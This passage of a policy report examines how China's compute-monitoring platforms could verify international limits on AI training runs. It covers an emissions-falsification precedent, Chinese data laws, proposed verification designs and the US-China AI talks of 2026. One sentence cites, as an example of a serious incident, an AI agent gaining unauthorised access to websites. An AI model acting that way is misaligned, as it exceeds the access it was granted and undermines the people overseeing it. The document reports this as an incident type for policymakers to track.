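### A precedent from power stations

China has tried to enforce a numerical limit with automatic monitors before. In 2007 the environment ministry required certain plants, mainly heavy polluters, to install continuous emissions monitoring systems, which measure the pollutants in a chimney. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public provincial websites. In July 2014 the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions",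 heavily polluted and populous areas such as those around Beijing and Shanghai.

The arrangement resembles Xiamen's. Each coal plant uploaded readings from equipment on its own site, and low readings let it avoid penalties. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared those readings with sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not alter.

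They collected monitor data for 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai from November 2013 to July 2016. The satellite cannot separate one chimney from its neighbours, so they compared only 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 km. They then estimated how far the monitor and satellite readings each fell after the deadline, adjusting for the season, the differences between plants in each year and, for the satellite, the weather.

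| Plants | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | −13.9% | Not compared |
| 35 isolated plants | −36.8% | −18.3% |
| Isolated plants outside key regions | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Isolated plants in key regions | −51% | About zero |

The percentages are logarithmic approximations that overstate the larger falls (the 51% is closer to 40%). Some difference between the columns is normal because the satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources. Outside the key regions, the two measurements agreed reasonably well. In the key regions, where the limit was four times as strict, the monitors recorded the largest fall, but the satellite recorded none.

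False reporting would explain that result, but the study could not prove it. Monitors in key regions recorded an average of 64.9 milligrams after the deadline, above the limit of 50, and the share of hours in compliance dropped from 100% to about half. If plants were understating their emissions, many still reported violations. Karplus and colleagues called for closer scrutiny of the data and accused no individual plant. They also cited earlier findings that local environmental bureaus had not been involved enough in testing the monitors when plants installed them, and had too few people for thorough field inspections.

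China punished falsification more severely as the system grew. The revised Environmental Protection Law, in force since 2015, lets the police detain managers responsible for faking monitoring data. From January 2017, after the period of the study, a judicial interpretation made it a crime for a major polluter to tamper with its automatic monitoring data while discharging pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Some offenders were officials. In 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed local environmental officials who had blocked the intakes of air-quality monitors with cotton gauze. The documents for the computing platforms contain no comparable penalty.

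### How far the precedent applies

The emissions study suggests that automatic reporting works fairly well when a rule is easy to meet and becomes less reliable as the rule gets harder to meet. Today's computing data are collected without any limit on training. Even if they are shown to be accurate now, they might not stay accurate once a limit gives developers a reason to falsify them.

A limit on training would be harder to check in several ways than one on sulphur dioxide. The chimney monitors measured the quantity that the law restricted, whereas a GPU rate is only a rough guide to FLOP. The provinces also published the emissions readings, so researchers abroad could test them, but Xiamen's centres encrypt the readings they send to the platform.

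Computation also releases nothing into the air that a satellite could measure. Electricity use is the nearest equivalent, but the records belong to Chinese grid companies, most of them state-owned, so a foreign government would have no counterpart to the NASA data.

Even with the satellite, the researchers detected a pattern across a group of plants and could not have proved that any one of them was guilty. They could use only 35 of their 256 plants and needed 33 months of data. An inspector of training runs would have to find a single violator, whose run might last only three months.

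## Who may see the data, and what would have to be added

A Chinese ministry can order a data centre to open its records, but a foreign inspector needs the Chinese government's consent. Small changes to the platforms would give the ministry much of what it needs to verify limits on training runs, while the inspector would need much larger changes.

### Which Chinese regulator could use the data

No Chinese agency seems to have both a national view of computing capacity and clear authority over how developers train models.

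| Body | Compute data it collects | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Data from provinces and key computing firms, through the China Computing Power Platform | Licenses telecom and data-centre businesses |
| NDRC and National Data Administration | Data from the monitoring platform at Pengcheng, and an annual survey of companies | Plan the national hubs |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | None known | Enforces rules on generative AI services for the public |

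Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, describes the same division and notes that China has no central body for AI safety. Some agencies lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The government has sent CAC and NDRC officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. MIIT is probably best placed to collect data on training, because its January 2026 notice applies directly to computing firms. But the CAC has more authority to act on that data, so the two would have to share records.

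No Chinese rule appears to use compute data for AI safety, although the proposed export control would require officials to count a model's FLOP. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains the current rules in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express). The binding Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let regulators examine training data, data labelling and algorithms. They apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a very large model for internal use without being covered. Version 3.0 of the AI safety governance framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. Zhao mentions no duty to report training compute under either document.

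One existing form records a company's name, computing power and models together. Under *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the National Data Administration surveys companies, laboratories and government bodies every year. The survey covers software and information firms with at least 20 million yuan in revenue that spend at least 10% of it on data technology. These firms report their social credit code, total computing power, share of AI servers and number of general-purpose large models. National laboratories list owned and rented computing power separately. An official could use these answers to identify every surveyed company that had built a general-purpose model and owned enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year.

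The Statistics Law forbids that use. Article 8 requires respondents to answer truthfully and completely, but under Article 28, answers that identify a respondent may be used only for statistics. If a company's answer showed that it had a huge cluster, a regulator could not use the answer to open a case against it.

The daily messages that data centres send to scheduling platforms are operating records, so Article 28 probably does not cover them. They do fall under a looser restriction, Article 38 of the Data Security Law, which limits state bodies to collecting and using data within their legal duties. MIIT collects its data to manage an industry, and it would have a stronger legal basis for using the data to verify limits on AI training runs if a regulation named AI safety as a second purpose.

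### Legal limits on disclosure to foreigners

Several Chinese laws restrict what a ministry, platform or company may show to an outsider.

| Rule | What it restricts | Does it cover compute data? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Law, Articles 11 and 28 | Officials must protect secrets learned in surveys, and nobody may pass on answers that identify a respondent | Yes for the annual survey, probably not for platform messages |
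| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval | Yes, if the inspector belongs to such a body |
| Data Security Law, Articles 21 and 31 | "Important data" need stronger protection and a security review before they leave China | Possibly, for a national list of large clusters |
| Data Security Law, Article 38 | State bodies must keep trade secrets and business information confidential | Yes, for tenants, prices and usage |
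| State Secrets Law, Article 13 | Officials may classify information on defence, the economy, and science and technology, among other subjects | Only data that officials have classified |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Protects valuable business information that its owner keeps secret | Yes for contracts, and perhaps for usage patterns |

It is hardest to tell what counts as "important data". The survey rules define the term as data whose leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, and they generally exclude data that affect only one organisation. One tenant's hourly GPU rates therefore seem to be excluded. But the record an inspector would need most, a national register of every large AI cluster with its chips and power supply, could count as important data.

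The survey already protects classified sites by requiring defence plants with a secret name to enter their public one instead. If the computing register followed the same practice, an inspector might find an entry for a military cluster without being able to tell what it was.

These laws would apply even if a developer cooperated voluntarily. Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, a developer that gave its logs to a foreign law-enforcement body without approval could be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases.

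Inspections could also expose the secrets of a data centre's customers other than the developer, such as a hospital or a bank. An inspector searching the centre's records for one large run would see how much computing each customer bought and when they used it, unless the platform removed their names first.

Most of these laws allow disclosure if the right authority approves it. A treaty could supply that approval, so the obstacle to sharing platform data is more political than legal. Article 28 of the Statistics Law, however, has no such provision for survey answers that identify a respondent. An agreement on training limits should therefore rely on platform records and new declarations rather than the annual survey.

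### Verification designs since Shavit

Researchers have proposed several ways to check whether states that do not trust each other are complying with an agreement on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that better access, such as inspections inside data centres, can often make up for their absence.

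*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, which matters more than their number. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six together would miss fewer than 2%. The Chinese platforms lack this independence because each data centre supplies all of its own records.

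*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers from more than twenty institutions, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some checks would require intrusive access.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction risks from AI, drafted a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would set FLOP thresholds to limit the scale of training and enforce them by tracking AI chips. It would also ban dangerous research but leave current applications in use. China's registers come closest to this design, although Xiamen's lacks the serial numbers needed for tracking.

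The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has authors from both countries. It recommends turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For a limit on training, the claim could be that no model from a given company has used more than 10^26 FLOP. The paper divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and says they differ in maturity. The scheduling platforms seem closest to the infrastructure-based kind.

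Compared with these designs, the Chinese system has much of the paperwork and almost none of the independent evidence.

| Element | What exists in China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Register of sites and chips | MIIT's registration of sites above 100 standard racks, and Xiamen's card register | Serial numbers, and proof that the list is complete |
| Tenant identity | Social credit codes in Xiamen's format | Parent companies, resellers' customers and owners' own use |
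| Usage reports | Hourly GPU rates for each tenant | Jobs and FLOP |
| Tamper-resistant measurement | None | Chips or sensors that the owner cannot alter |
| Random inspection | Energy inspections, with the companies named in advance | Surprise visits and the right to examine jobs |
| Re-running samples of training | None | Stored data, code and intermediate weights |
| Privacy-preserving proofs | General plans for the technology | Any use on compute records |

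Privacy-preserving computing lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. The *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), issued by NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT, include it in the same architecture as compute monitoring and scheduling. The guidelines schedule pilot projects until 2026 and larger facilities for 2027 and 2028. They are mainly about trading and sharing data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published a translation, noted that they do not identify who will implement or enforce the plan.

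The technique could partly address the objection about commercial secrets. If two sister companies in different cities split the work on one model, their platforms could add the figures in encrypted form and show an inspector only that the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The inspector would not see either company's figure or any customer's name. But the method doesn't check the inputs, so if one company entered a false number, the total would be false too.

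### The smallest additions, in order of cost

The table lists the possible additions in rough order of cost, with the objection each party would be likely to raise. The cheapest are changes to a form, software, meters and inspectors fall in the middle, and the most expensive need new hardware.

| Addition | China | Developers | Foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each job's number and chips, the tenant's parent company and the owner's own use | It burdens firms that the state wants to grow | Platform operators may be competitors | Developers fill in the form themselves |
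| 2. Keep job logs for a year and lodge a sealed code every day | It commits the state to opening logs later | Stored logs can leak | The code does not prove that the log was true |
| 3. Report chip counters | Nobody has published a test on Huawei's chips | The readings reveal how efficient their software is | The owner can alter the readings |
| 4. Meter each large cluster separately | It exposes the load of sensitive sites | Installation interrupts work | A meter cannot show who ran what |
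| 5. Visit sites at random | Foreigners would see which chips China has | Visitors could steal secrets | Long notice would make visits useless |
| 6. Re-run samples of training | Trade secrets would leave companies' control | They must hand over data, code and weights | Different chips may give slightly different results |
| 7. Install tamper-resistant chips or sensors | Foreign devices could contain backdoors | The devices could slow or stop their machines | Chinese devices could contain backdoors |

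**New fields.** The best time to add new fields is now, while the national committee on data standards is still working on its interface for monitoring computing power. Once thousands of data centres have written software for the format, every change will cost more. Developers have a serious objection, because China Telecom runs a scheduling platform and also trains its own large models. A rival that reported its job sizes there would reveal to China Telecom when its next model was due. A regulator could avoid this by collecting job data directly instead of through the operators' commercial platforms.

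**Sealed logs.** A data centre could run each day's complete job log through SM3, the hash function that Xiamen's centres already use to sign their messages, and send only the resulting 32-byte code to an inspector. Adding a secret random number to the log first would stop the inspector from guessing its contents. If the inspector later asked for a day's log, any change made after the code was sent would produce a different code. For the 52 largest sites, a year's codes would total about 0.6 megabytes.

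This would prevent anyone from altering the log after suspicion arose, and the data could stay in China until someone had a reason to ask for them. A developer that planned to deceive from the start could still seal a false log.

Chip counters for tensor pipe activity and clock speed would considerably narrow the estimate of FLOP on Nvidia chips. A Chinese regulator could make good use of the new fields, the stored logs and these counters. For a foreign inspector, they would mainly provide detailed claims for someone to check on site.

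The grid company or another outside body would have to install and read the new meter, because the owner usually controls the existing ones.

**Random visits.** Visits work much better when sites also store logs. A team that inspects one of the 52 sites each week reaches about 13 of them during a 90-day run, so it has only a 25% chance of visiting a particular site while the run is under way. If sites had to keep sealed logs and counter readings for a year, a visit months after the run could still turn up evidence of it.

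Within a site, an inspector needs to check only a modest sample of records to have a good chance of finding a false one. Suppose a developer has falsified the records for 5% of a cluster's server-days (one server working for one day), and that a thorough check always exposes a false record. An inspector who checks 45 server-days at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one that was falsified. If the developer had falsified only 1%, the inspector would need to check 230 for the same chance.

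China's strongest objection concerns chips rather than AI models. An inspector who visits a data centre or reads a register like Xiamen's learns which Nvidia chips are there. The United States restricts exports of those chips, so American inspectors could use a safety agreement to look for smuggled hardware and measure China's progress with its own chips. An agreement could reduce the problem by using inspectors from a neutral body, or by having the register give each site's total computing power in P without naming the chips. Omitting the chip names would make the total harder to check.

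**Re-running training** is the only addition in the table that directly tests whether the declared computation took place. It need not repeat much of the run. Repeating 0.1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 10^23 FLOP, or about four days on a 1,000 P cluster at 30% of peak speed. Both sides would have to trust the cluster, and the developer would have to allow its data and weights onto it. Re-running could not reveal an undeclared run on other machines, so the inspector would still need the register and the visits.

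**Tamper-resistant devices.** Neither side would readily accept the other's hardware. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Shih and colleagues call for research on verification tools that both countries can trust. That research would have to come before any installation. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urges the American government to speed up the same kind of technology. But it would base the trigger for a slowdown on how far AI had automated AI research, and a FLOP count is only indirect evidence of that.

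### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have been setting up a dialogue on AI since September 2026. The published accounts of it mention neither limits on training runs nor compute data.

On 20 September, after a meeting with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After the presidents met in Washington later that week, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign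 ministry described the same two results, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, in the account given by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The incident channel would exchange little information relevant to a training limit. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

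In November Bessent widened the agenda slightly. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such tests show what a finished model can do and need no record of the chips that trained it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention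 of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments are therefore willing to announce commitments without a verification plan. This does not show that they would reject such a plan for training runs, because a limit on FLOP is much easier to check than a promise about military command.

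Computing power is on the wider agenda, but as a trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. This makes it harder for American officials to present a request for Chinese compute records as a safety measure. The Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from a social media account linked to Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If American developers had already trained models above 10^26 FLOP, Chinese officials would see a common cap at that level as a way to preserve the American lead.

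Washington also has objections. VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The commentary in Delo notes that no federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The United States would therefore have little to offer in return, and Beijing could reasonably refuse to open its platforms to a government that could not produce equivalent records.

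Researchers outside government are further ahead than the governments. Shih and colleagues published their joint proposals five days after the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that could disrupt the official talks. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
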